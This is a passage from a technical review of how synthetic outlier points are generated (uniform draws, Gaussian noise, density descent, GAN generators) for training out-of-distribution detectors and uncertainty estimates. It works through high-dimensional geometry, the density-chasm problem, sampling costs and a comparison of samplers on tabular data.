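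This is possible because the synthetic points are abnormal in many coordinates at once, whereas a realistic fault may affect only one or two. At $d = 100$, a uniform point has on average 50 coordinates outside the range of the data. Even among a million such points, the one with the fewest typically has about 26.

The points do not determine the border, so where it falls depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner that always chose a central cube, with faces halfway between the data and the nearest synthetic points, would accept a cube with side about 0.69 at $d = 100$. One that preferred to use few coordinates might choose the 30-sensor rule.

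The bias can also help. Heiss and colleagues connect the part of their network that outputs uncertainty to the last hidden layer of the part that makes predictions, so that the uncertainty part can reuse the features that matter for the task. In their example, a network that recognises facial expressions should become more uncertain when the eyes and mouth look unfamiliar, but not when only the background colour changes. With this design, what the network learns on distant points may transfer to nearer ones.

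### Easy points and vanishing gradients

More draws would help if each one changed the network a little. With the logistic loss, however, a point that the classifier already recognises as synthetic has very little effect. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, so that its probability for "real" is $e^{f}/(1+e^{f})$. The loss on a synthetic point is $\ln(1+e^{f})$, and its derivative with respect to the score is

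$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f}\ln\!\big(1+e^{f}\big) = \frac{e^{f}}{1+e^{f}} .$$

For a synthetic point, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score equals the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.000045 at a score of −10, so the derivatives of a million synthetic points with scores of −10 add up to about as much as those of 91 points with scores of 0. The derivative on real points also approaches 0 once the classifier confidently identifies them as real. In high dimensions uniform points are easy to tell apart from real ones, so training soon reaches this state, and new uniform points then add almost no information about the border.

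Similarly, the derivative of the penalty $e^{-cu}$ that Heiss and colleagues use shrinks at the same rate as the penalty itself. Here $c$ is a fixed constant, not the ratio above. In their experiments with one-dimensional functions they set $c = 30$, so at $u = 0.5$ the derivative is $e^{-15}$ times its value at zero, or about three ten-millionths of it.

By contrast, the derivative of Jain and colleagues' variance term with respect to one member's prediction $\mu_m$ is $2(\mu_m - \bar\mu)/M$, for $M$ members with average prediction $\bar\mu$, so its magnitude grows as the members disagree more. Distant points therefore keep influencing training, but their influence widens disagreement that already exists. The variance stops increasing only when the predictions reach the limits of their range, which Jain and colleagues assume is bounded.

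They also tried two variants that treat synthetic points unequally. One weights each point by its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours in the current batch of real data, so the farthest points count most. In a high-dimensional box these distances are nearly equal, so the weights are too. The other starts from a uniform point and takes one gradient step towards lower variance, to find an input where the ensemble is more confident than it should be. Searching for such inputs, rather than relying on chance to draw them, takes up to twice the computing time, and a single step from a uniform starting point may still end far from the data.

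### The density chasm

Researchers who estimate density ratios have studied the same difficulty. They train a classifier to tell samples of $p$ from samples of $q$ and compute $p(x)/q(x)$ from its output, as above. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that this method fails when the two distributions are far apart, because the classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate even with a poor estimate of the ratio. They call this the density-chasm problem and observed it whenever the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In the cube example, the divergence between the data and the uniform points passes 20 nats at $d = 29$.

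Their simplest demonstration uses a model with one adjustable parameter to estimate the density ratio between two one-dimensional Gaussians, with standard deviations $10^{-6}$ and 1. The model can represent the true ratio exactly, and a grid search finds the minimum of the loss, so neither a poor model nor poor optimisation can explain an error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Over the range they plotted, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The divergence in this example is about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rule of thumb and not a sharp threshold.

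A nearly flat loss can also slow training. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes an earlier remedy, for a restricted family of distributions, that replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one and normalises the gradient. These changes can help the classifier reach the minimum sooner, but in the one-parameter example the minimum is in the wrong place, and only better or more samples can move it.

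Rhodes and colleagues make the classification harder by mixing real points with points from the other distribution in varying proportions. This produces a chain of intermediate datasets, and they train a classifier for each neighbouring pair. Multiplying the estimated ratios gives the ratio between the two ends of the chain. This method largely fixed the one-dimensional example with the same 10,000 samples. If the far end of the chain is a uniform distribution, the first datasets in the chain are real points with a little noise mixed in, which closely resembles local sampling.

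Later work refines this idea and still avoids comparing very different distributions directly. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct estimators are fast but can deteriorate seriously when the distributions differ greatly, and it follows a continuous path between the distributions instead. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) deliberately creates the density chasm with pairs of Gaussians that grow further apart as the dimension rises. Path methods can also fail. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) tested several on estimating a divergence in nats, allowing each only two evaluations of its network. When the true value was 20, one earlier method had a mean squared error of 284, compared with 400 for always answering zero. When the true value was 40, another earlier method had an error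 of 500 and the new method had an error of 0.72. Estimation is therefore still possible above 20 nats for a method that uses intermediate distributions well.

A detector does not need the full ratio, which weakens the analogy. Its target $p/(p+cu)$ stays between 0 and 1, while $p/u$ in the cube example is $2^d$ inside the data. For this reason, *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends the ratio of $p$ to an equal mixture of $p$ and $q$, which is bounded, easier to estimate and more robust where data are scarce. With $q = u$ and $c = 1$, this ratio is twice the detector's target. Yet even in a one-dimensional Gaussian example, the estimate had large errors in a region with few samples, because the network extrapolated linearly there. The boundary region of a high-dimensional dataset also has few samples.

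For photographs near a data manifold, the density ratio may not exist. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem for sequences of events. It distinguishes thin overlap, where the ratio exists but is hard to estimate, from data on a lower-dimensional set, which have no density from which to form a ratio. In the second case, an estimator must add assumptions or smooth the distributions. If photographs lay exactly on such a surface, the ideal detector would accept only points on it, and would reject a familiar photograph with an invisible change to one pixel. A detector that also accepted images near the surface would almost never be wrong about a uniform point, but uniform points could not be used to determine how far from the surface it should accept images.

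### Exact volumes do not solve the problem

So far the trouble might seem to lie in random sampling, which happens to miss the region that matters. The loss used by Heiss and colleagues shows why better integration is not enough. With $\hat f(x)$ for the prediction and $\hat r(x)$ for the uncertainty output, the full loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \pi_{\text{sqr}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r(x_i)^2 + \pi_{\text{exp}}\,\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}\int_X e^{-c\,\hat r(x)}\,dx ,$$

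together with a penalty on large weights. The sums run over the $n$ training points and the integral over the whole input box $X$, and the constants $\pi_{\text{sqr}}$ and $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ set the weights. Heiss and colleagues replace the integral with a Monte Carlo estimate, the average over $l$ uniform points $\tilde x_j$:

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{-c\,\hat r(\tilde x_j)} .$$

Because each term lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most $1/(2\sqrt{l})$ in any number of dimensions, or 0.044 for 128 points. But the boundary region around the data contributes almost nothing to the integral. In the cube example at $d = 100$, a network might have zero uncertainty inside a central cube and very high uncertainty outside it. If the central cube has side 0.5, like the data, the integral is about $10^{-30}$. If it has side 0.8, the uncertainty is wrongly zero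 in a vast region around the data, but the integral is still only $2 \times 10^{-10}$. With $\pi_{\text{exp}} = 0.01$, as in the paper's one-dimensional experiments, this mistake adds $2 \times 10^{-12}$ to the loss, even if the integral is computed exactly.

For high-dimensional inputs, Heiss and colleagues suggest concentrating the integral near the data manifold, either by sampling from a large unlabelled dataset that represents this region or by learning a suitable distribution with a generative network.

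Menon and Williamson avoid sampling for one class of models. With a squared loss on the background and a score function built from a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, they can combine the integral over the background with the usual penalty on complicated functions. This gives a single modified penalty that can be minimised without synthetic points. The resulting method is closely related to the one-class support vector machine. An exact uniform background acts much like an extra penalty on scores that are large or not smooth, and the choice of kernel still determines how far the accepted region extends beyond the data.

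The effects of sampling error and the choice of reference are easiest to separate in decision trees. A tree divides the box into smaller boxes, called nodes, by cutting one coordinate at a time, and a random forest averages many such trees. In *One Class Splitting Criteria for Random Forests*, Goix, Drougard and colleagues (2016) wanted to grow trees that separate normal data from uniform outliers. A small node would almost never contain a sampled outlier, so they first replaced the number of outliers in each node with its expected value, the total number of outliers times the node's share of the box's volume, which removes the sampling error.

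It did not produce useful trees. If a cut sends $n_L$ real points and $n'_L$ outliers to the left, and $n_R$ and $n'_R$ to the right, a standard criterion chooses the cut with the lowest value of

$$\frac{n_L\,n'_L}{n_L+n'_L}+\frac{n_R\,n'_R}{n_R+n'_R} .$$

With 1,000 outliers in the whole box, a node that holds 1,000 real points and a millionth of the box's volume, like the data cube at $d = 20$, has an expected outlier count of 0.001. If a cut halves the node's volume and puts 900 real points on the left and 100 on the right, the criterion is 0.001. It is the same for a cut with 500 on each side, so the ninefold difference in density doesn't affect the score. A cut that trims off an empty tenth of the node scores 0.0009, so the algorithm selects it. Goix and colleagues observed in practice that the cuts left almost all the data on one side.

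Assuming more outliers moves the problem from the small nodes to the top of the tree. To distinguish eight positions along each coordinate, a tree needs nodes with a volume of $2^{-3d}$, which is about one billionth at $d = 10$. If there are enough outliers to matter in nodes this small, they outnumber the real points about a billion to one near the top of the tree, and this reversed imbalance makes the criterion fail there.

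Goix and colleagues therefore gave up the fixed uniform reference. Before each cut, they assume that the node contains as many outliers as real points, spread evenly within it. In the example, the cut into 900 and 100 now has the lowest score, 405, compared with 474 for the trimming cut and 500 for the even division, so the tree detects the difference in density. As the nodes shrink, the assumed outliers gather around the data. They tested the resulting forest on 12 datasets with 3 to 164 features, measuring the chance that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal point. The average was 0.85, level with the best of seven other methods. The benchmark does not include the version with a fixed uniform reference, so the evidence against it is the calculation and the bad cuts that Goix and colleagues saw.

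Unlike a tree, a neural network can apply what it learns in distant regions to a node that contains no outliers. Trees, at least, still fail with exact counting, so a larger or more even uniform sample would not fix the problem.

### Clean labels

The same geometry supports Sipple's argument that, in high dimensions, few uniform points land among the real data and get a wrong label. In the one-dimensional example with a gap, 60 per cent of the uniform points landed among the real data. In the cube example, the proportion is half at $d = 1$, about one in a thousand at $d = 10$, and one in a million at $d = 20$. At $d = 100$, the expected number of such points in a million draws is about $10^{-24}$.

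The formula for the ideal classifier shows the benefit of sampling near the data. Inside the data cube, the data density is $p = 2^d$ and the uniform density is $u = 1$, so with equal numbers of real and synthetic points the ideal output is $1/(1+2^{-d})$. This is 0.67 at $d = 1$ and 0.999 at $d = 10$. In high dimensions, the ideal output for typical real inputs therefore stays close to 1 under uniform sampling, even if synthetic points far outnumber real ones. Where a local sampler's points are as dense as the data, the ideal output is only 0.5. A local sampler must place its points close enough to the data to mark the border but far enough away that they are correctly labelled as out-of-distribution, and the right distance can vary across the dataset.

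## Local sampling: how the points are made, what they cover and what they cost

A local sampler starts from the training data, so its points stay near that data, where uniform draws rarely land. It needs a rule for how far to move and in which direction. Published methods range from adding random noise to training a second neural network to generate the points.

### Making the points

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, use noise. At each training step they copy the current batch of inputs and add an independent Gaussian random number to every coordinate:

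$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

The scale $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For columns that hold categories, they suggest switching entries at random instead. The network then minimises the average of

$$-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

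The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, and $p_{\text{prior}}$ is a wide Gaussian centred on $y$, the known answer at the original point. The network therefore learns to predict a similar answer for a noisy copy, but with a wide error bar. In a Bayesian version, the weights of the last layer have a probability distribution, and the penalty widens the spread of predictions that this distribution produces. The extra uncertainty then counts as epistemic rather than as scatter in the data.

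Noise can also move a point further into the data. Segonne and colleagues independently had the same idea but dropped it, because noisy copies that stay in-distribution make the model too uncertain there. Instead, they estimate the data's density by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. They then draw as many starting points from the data distribution as there are training inputs, and move each one in the direction in which the estimated density falls fastest. In their regression experiments, they repeat this up to five times with a learning rate of 0.4, after rescaling every column to a standard deviation of one. They train the network's predictions first and its uncertainty afterwards, so the synthetic points cannot distort the predictions.

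Where the points end up depends on the density estimate. The slope is zero at a peak, so a point that starts there does not move. A point that starts between two clusters can settle in the valley there, which helps if the gap matters but leaves the outer border uncovered. Segonne and colleagues warn that some low-density spots are uninformative, though they saw no significant harm when they kept the density estimates conservative. The number of steps mattered little. On a carbon nanotube dataset, going from zero to ten steps changed their two main scores by less than 0.1.

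Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, leave the choice of points to a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two parts: a generator that turns random numbers into artificial inputs, and a discriminator that tries to tell these from real ones. As the two train against each other, the generator's output comes to resemble the data. Lee and colleagues add a term that involves the classifier:

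$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(y \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\ln(1 - D(x))].$$

$D(x)$ is the discriminator's probability that $x$ is real, $P_\theta$ gives the classifier's class probabilities, and $\mathcal{U}$ assigns every class the same probability. The last two terms are the usual GAN objective, which moves generated points towards the data. The first term moves them towards places where the classifier's class probabilities are nearly equal, so together the terms should put the points at the edge of the data. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, and then the classifier, which is trained to label real points correctly and give every class equal probability on generated ones.

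This is somewhat circular, because the first term rewards the generator for finding inputs where the classifier is already unsure, while the classifier most needs training on inputs where it is wrongly confident. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) reverses the generator's goal for this reason.

The circularity also weakens Lee and colleagues' demonstration. In two dimensions, their generated points lined the edge of the data, but the classifier that guided the generator had already trained on synthetic points from a small box around the data. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment without first training the classifier on those points. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of its edge.

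### Does uncertainty spread outward?

All three methods leave most of the input box without synthetic points. They rely on the hypothesis, which Hafner and colleagues state explicitly, that training a model to be highly uncertain near the boundary of the training data will also make it highly uncertain everywhere further out.

The first evidence came from small examples. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units on two Gaussian classes in the box $[-50, 50]^2$. The classifier remained overconfident near the data when they used 100 synthetic points from the whole box. When they took the 100 points from the inner box $[-20, 20]^2$ instead, it was confident only at the data and unsure throughout the rest of the large box.

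The points from the inner box were also drawn uniformly, but that box has only 16 per cent of the large box's area. Lee and colleagues expect that enough points from the large box would have worked too. About 625 would match the density of the 100 points in the inner box. If the inner box still covered 40 per cent of each range and held 100 points, matching its density would take nearly a million points from the large box in ten dimensions and about nine billion in 20.

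Hafner and colleagues trained networks on a noisy sine wave, with data in two separate bands. An ordinary Bayesian network was overconfident outside the bands, but the same network became uncertain there when trained with noisy copies of the training inputs. The exact noise scale mattered little above a small threshold.

In the regression example of Segonne and colleagues, the data scatter most in the middle and less towards the edges. The researchers wanted the uncertainty outside the data to return to the highest level seen inside. Without synthetic points it settled at an arbitrary constant, and only synthetic points near the data gave the extrapolation they wanted.

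They also compared near points with very distant ones on two real datasets, measuring how far the model's distribution over noise levels on out-of-distribution inputs was from the intended one. On power-plant data with four inputs, the distance was 0.655 without synthetic points, 0.019 with near points and 0.023 with distant ones. On white-wine data with 11 inputs, the figures were 1.719, 0.072 and 0.941. The distant points came from adding noise with a standard deviation of 15, which with 11 inputs moves them about 50 times the data's standard deviation from their starting points. A box built from the range of the data would be far smaller, so the wine result is evidence against very distant points rather than against uniform sampling itself.

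#### Why a network need not behave this way

Suppose a classifier with ReLU units has training data up to $x = 1$ and synthetic points at $x = 1.5$. At $x = 1$ the score of class A is 5 higher than that of class B, and at $x = 1.5$ the penalty has made the two scores equal. Between these points, the lead of class A falls by 10 per unit of distance. The loss does not require this slope to change just after 1.5. If it stays the same, class B leads by 10 at $x = 2.5$ and has a probability of 0.99995.

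Vernekar and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They used two Gaussian clusters and the same kind of network as Lee and colleagues, placed the synthetic points close around the clusters, and tested on the whole box $[-50, 50]^2$. The network made highly confident predictions at many distant test points. The result was similar with other numbers of hidden units and input dimensions, and less extreme with sigmoid units, whose output is bounded. When they trained on synthetic points from the whole box, the problem disappeared.

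Lee and colleagues saw the opposite, possibly because their inner box extended well beyond the data, so the network had to stay flat over a wide band. In the example above, a second synthetic point at $x = 2$ would force the extra bend.

The type of output also matters. Vernekar and colleagues added a "reject" class for synthetic points, and the classifier then correctly rejected the distant test points when trained with the same boundary points. The reject score has to rise between the data and the synthetic points, and if it keeps rising beyond them, the classifier rejects more distant inputs with greater confidence. Equal class scores require an exact balance, which is easily lost farther from the data. A separate uncertainty output can also keep rising, provided that higher values are never penalised. Vernekar and colleagues do not claim that the method is guaranteed to work, since the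 reject score could level off or fall in a direction without synthetic points.

Random initialisation is another source of variation. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), 100 small networks that differed only in their random seed made widely varying predictions on an interval without training data. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the networks' behaviour there much more predictable. This supports training in the gap itself, but gives little support to the idea that a network will reliably extend a pattern into regions where it has never trained.

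#### Evidence from images

Image experiments give mixed results. A common measure is the share of unfamiliar images a detector catches when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Lee and colleagues first trained on real images as outliers. A classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) trained to be unsure about CIFAR-10 photographs caught all the Gaussian static and practically all the photographs from two other collections. In the reverse arrangement, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be unsure about house numbers caught 99.8 per cent of house numbers, but only 3.3 per cent of the static and about 10 per cent of the other photographs, fewer than the 14 per cent or so that an ordinary classifier caught.

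The reject class caught none of the static or the other photographs. House numbers probably lie to one side of the CIFAR-10 photographs instead of surrounding them, so training on house numbers did not make the network uncertain in other directions.

The GAN did better. When house numbers were the familiar images, it raised the share of unfamiliar images caught from 46–49 per cent to 90–99 per cent, depending on the test collection. When CIFAR-10 images were the familiar ones, the share rose from about 14 per cent to 25–39 per cent. Accuracy on familiar images barely changed in either case. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each test collection. An extra term to make the generated images more varied added about ten percentage points on two of the CIFAR-10 tests but cut the share of house numbers caught from 25 to 13 per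 cent.

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) later trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each, and tested them on uniform static, which lies far from the training data. A classifier trained with the GAN method of Lee and colleagues accepted 71 per cent of the static as clothing. One trained with a reject class and synthetic points around an estimated data manifold accepted 0.2 per cent. When the training images were handwritten digits, neither method accepted any static. So a classifier trained on synthetic points near the data can also reject very distant images, even in 784 dimensions. However, the comparison changed both the output and the points, so it cannot separate their effects.

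### Distance, direction and the data manifold

When we add noise of scale $s$ to each of $d$ coordinates, the squared length of the displacement has mean $s^2 d$ and standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{2d}$. The length is therefore close to

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \approx s\sqrt{d},$$

with a standard deviation of about $0.7s$ when $d$ is large. At $d = 784$ and $s = 0.1$, nearly every noisy copy lies about 2.8 from its original, give or take 0.07. For a chosen radius $r$ we set $s = r/\sqrt{d}$. This control over distance is the main geometric advantage of local noise, since a uniform draw lands wherever the box puts it.

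Controlling the direction is much harder. Suppose we want a synthetic point within 30 degrees of every direction around one training point. The share of all directions within an angle $\theta$ of a given one is at most $\tfrac12 (\sin\theta)^{d-1}$, which for 30 degrees equals $2^{-d}$. We therefore need at least $2^d$ points: about 1,000 at $d = 10$, a million at $d = 20$ and $10^{236}$ at $d = 784$. Accepting an angle of 60 degrees reduces the minimum at $d = 100$ to about three million for each training point, but at $d = 784$ it is still above $10^{49}$. Local sampling therefore still needs exponentially many points to cover the directions, although it removes the problem with distances that uniform sampling of the box also has.

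When the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, noise added to a training point mostly moves it off the manifold. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions near the point, the noise has $k$ independent components along it and $d - k$ perpendicular to it. All are the same size on average, so the expected share of the squared displacement along the manifold is $k/d$. With 10 dimensions out of 784, this is 1.3 per cent, so a copy that moves one unit in total moves only about 0.11 along the manifold. Even with the 152 dimensions that Stanczuk and colleagues estimated for the digit 9, the share is 19 per cent.

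A noisy image of a seven looks like the same seven under static, not like a letter or a new symbol, which would lie near the surface on which images of handwriting are found. Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, added noise at three scales to images and acknowledge that noise cannot capture the characteristics of real unfamiliar data. They still report perfect separation of clothing from digits. They got the same score after swapping the roles of the clean and noisy images in training, so the result is hard to attribute to where the noise placed the points.

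The second study by Vernekar and colleagues treats the two kinds of direction separately. They train a variational autoencoder that compresses each image into a few numbers. To make points off the manifold, they calculate how the reconstruction changes with each of these numbers, choose a random direction perpendicular to all the changes, and move the image by 0.1 to 1 unit. To make points at the manifold's edge, they fit a Gaussian to each class in the compressed space, draw points on the ellipsoid that encloses 95 per cent of the training data, and decode them into images.

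Vernekar and colleagues compress each digit image to eight numbers. Once we rescale the ellipsoid to a sphere, a 30-degree cover needs a minimum of only $2^8 = 256$ points per class. The remaining 776 directions lead off the manifold, and they call covering these for every training image "quite expensive". However, a few points in these directions were enough for good results in their tests.

This is plausible if the network does not treat the 776 directions as unrelated. The perpendicular moves mostly altered the image background. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position, so learning to detect speckle in one corner helps it detect speckle elsewhere. Moves along the manifold have less uniform effects. When trained on digits 0 to 4, the classifier still accepted 23 per cent of digits 5 to 9, slightly more than the GAN method did.

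One can also draw the points in feature space, for instance from the tails of Gaussians fitted to a network's internal features, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes.

### Too close and too far

The earlier cube example shows how much the results depend on the noise scale $s$. The data lie in a central cube of side 0.5, and the boundary region extends 0.05 beyond it. We add noise with $s = 0.05$ to random training points. In each coordinate, a noisy value stays within the range of the data with probability 0.92, and within the wider range of the boundary region with probability 0.983. Raising these probabilities to the power $d$ gives the shares in the table.

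| $d$ | Noisy copies still inside the data | Noisy copies in the boundary region | Draws per boundary point, noise | Draws per boundary point, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 12% | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 44% | 41% | 2.4 | 197 |
| 20 | 19% | 53% | 1.9 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 19% | 5.4 | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 784 | $5 \times 10^{-27}$% | 0.0002% | 530,000 | $10^{174}$ |

In two dimensions the noise scale is too small. Most noisy copies land among real data and are labelled "uncertain" there, compared with a quarter of uniform draws. Noise also reaches the boundary region hardly more often than uniform sampling does. As in the gap example, the real points can counteract these labels only if the penalty is moderate. In one of Hafner and colleagues' models, a smaller noise scale gave better predicted probabilities but less accurate predictions.

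At $d = 784$ the same scale is too large, because small excursions in many coordinates add up and almost every copy overshoots the boundary region in at least one coordinate. Reducing $s$ to 0.01 puts nearly all copies in the region. A scale of 0.5 would move a copy 14 units before any clipping to the box, more than the typical distance of 11.4 between two uniform draws. A classifier would recognise such points as easily as uniform static, and they would soon stop contributing to training.

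No single noise scale suits a dataset with a tight cluster and a loose one. Noise just large enough to move points out of the tight cluster may leave most copies of the loose cluster's points among their neighbours. Setting the scale for each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours would help. Following the density also helps, because density depends on local spacing.

With a suitable scale, noisy copies can expose mistakes that uniform points miss. At $d = 100$ and $s = 0.05$, a noisy copy is outside the range of the data in about eight coordinates on average, compared with 50 for a uniform draw. A million uniform points would almost certainly contain no counterexample to the classifier that checked only 30 of 100 sensors. About 8 per cent of noisy copies stay within range on all 30 of those sensors, so a million noisy copies would contain roughly 82,000 counterexamples.

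These points still do not cover the boundary region. If each point covers everything within 0.1 of it in every coordinate, covering the region takes at least 3.4 billion points at $d = 20$ and $5 \times 10^{47}$ at $d = 100$. A million noisy copies at $d = 20$ therefore cover at most 0.03 per cent of it. Their advantage is that about half of them provide information about the border, but the network has to generalise from these to the rest of the border.

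### What the points cost

If we make $K$ synthetic points for each of the $n$ training points, the estimator must process $nK$ additional inputs in each pass through the data, whichever method we use. Setting $K = 1$ therefore roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The table lists the computation each method needs to make the points.

| Method | Preparation | Work to make $nK$ points |
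|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Find the range of each column | $nKd$ random numbers |
| Gaussian noise | Choose a scale | $nKd$ random numbers and additions |
| Density descent with $T$ steps and $C$ mixture components | Fit the density model | About $nKTCd$ operations |
| Noise with a nearest-neighbour filter | Choose a scale and a minimum distance | About $n^2Kd$ operations |
| Generator | Choose and tune two extra networks | $nK$ passes through the generator, plus its training |

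Uniform draws and noisy copies both take almost no compute. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs has about 647,000 weights, and training on one example takes roughly three multiplications per weight, or 1.9 million. Drawing 784 random numbers is negligible next to that, so compute is no reason to prefer uniform draws to noisy copies.

Density descent takes more computation, but we need to make the points only once if we reuse them throughout training. Moving one point takes about 10,000 operations with five steps, 100 mixture components and 20 columns. Segonne and colleagues tested their method on image models, placing the points in a compressed space and taking up to ten steps. Total training time rose by about a quarter, from 408 to 504 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and from 2,023 to 2,574 seconds on CIFAR-10. A good density estimate is harder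 to get than the extra computation, and they name the need for one as the method's main limitation.

A nearest-neighbour filter discards noisy copies that lie too close to any real point. A simple version compares every copy with every training point. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with one copy of each, this takes about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, the same as 24 passes of these copies through the network above. For a table with 10,000 rows and 20 columns, it takes two billion, a small fraction of the computation needed for training.

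Using a generator takes the most computation. In each round, Lee and colleagues' classifier processes a real batch and a generated batch for its own update, then another generated batch to guide the generator. This triples the classifier's usual work, not counting the work of the generator and the discriminator. Lee and colleagues also chose among 21 penalty weights, two batch sizes and three learning rates, so trying every combination would take 126 runs. Segonne and colleagues rejected GANs because of this computational burden and because their training is unstable.

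The comparison changes when we count only useful points. In the cube example at $d = 20$, a user who trains on every draw must train on 28,000 uniform points to get one in the boundary region, but on only about two noisy copies. If the user discards the distant uniform draws before training, finding one boundary point takes 560,000 random numbers, which is practical when the boundary region is known exactly, as it is for a cube. With real data, the user must also check each draw against the training points, and at $d = 100$ filtering is impractical because it would still require $10^{22}$ draws. Even the extra quarter of training time for density descent is small by comparison.

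Points drawn uniformly from the whole box are also useful. In the two-dimensional test by Vernekar and colleagues, such points removed the confident predictions far from the data that boundary points had left in place. Replacing a tenth of the noisy copies with uniform draws reduces the number of boundary points by a tenth and adds no computing time.

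## Controlled comparisons of samplers on tabular data

Unlike the examples with cubes and Gaussian clusters, real tables have related columns and contain outliers that follow no simple rule. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) compares 11 ways of making synthetic points on 16 real datasets with 5 to 166 columns. Most of these are classification datasets in which one class, such as patients with a disease, serves as the genuine outliers.

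The experiments kept at most 1,000 records per dataset and rescaled every column from 0 to 1. Each detector was trained on 70 per cent of the normal records and an equal number of synthetic points, then tested on separating the remaining normal records from outliers. Every combination was run 20 times.

All the detectors were support vector machines, in three versions. Two learned to tell real points from synthetic ones, one with default settings and one with settings from a grid search. The third learned from real points alone and used the synthetic points only to choose its settings.

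The score was the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and true labels. If a detector catches $TP$ outliers, misses $FN$, raises $FP$ false alarms and correctly accepts $TN$ normal records, it equals

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} .$$

The Matthews correlation is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 on average for guessing. Suppose a test set has 300 normal records and 30 outliers. A detector that labels every record normal is right 91 per cent of the time, and so is one that catches 15 outliers and raises 15 false alarms. The first has a Matthews correlation of 0, by convention, and the second has 0.45.

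| Sampler | How it makes a point | Mean score when used in training | Rank correlation of that score with number of columns | Mean score when used as test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Gaussian | Draws each value from a Gaussian fitted to that column | 0.47 | +0.05 | 0.29 |
| Scaled noise | Adds noise of widely varying size to a real point | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Shuffled columns | Draws each value separately from those in its column | 0.39 | +0.01 | 0.20 |
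| Extreme values | Sets two values of a real point to their column's minimum or maximum | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| Local spheres | Draws from a sphere around a real point that reaches about as far as its ten nearest neighbours | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Boundary shift | Moves points at the edge of the data outwards | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Latin hypercube | Spreads points evenly over each column's range | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
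| Uniform box | Draws from a box slightly larger than the data's range | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
| Bounding sphere | Draws uniformly from a sphere around all the data | 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian tails | Draws every value more than three standard deviations from its column's mean | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Small uniform noise | Shifts each value of a real point slightly | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

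If a detector raises 30 alarms in the test set above, 15 or 16 of them are correct at a score of 0.47, and about 10 are correct at a score of 0.26. The choice of sampler therefore mattered a good deal, while the three versions of the support vector machine performed almost the same, with average scores of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31.

### What the better samplers had in common

Latin hypercube points, which are spread more evenly, scored the same as independent uniform draws. Sampling from the bounding sphere was no better. The top five samplers all produce points with mostly ordinary values, whereas a uniform draw usually has unusual values in many columns at once.

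The best sampler neither starts from training points nor avoids them, so it isn't strictly local. Its points differ from real records mainly because they lack the dependence between columns. In a table of motors, for example, it would produce cold motors at full load. Shuffling the columns, which came third, has the same effect. Both methods would fail on a table whose columns were independent Gaussians, since the synthetic points would then have the same distribution as the data. Steinbuss and Böhm leave open the question of when synthetic outliers become too similar to real records to be useful.

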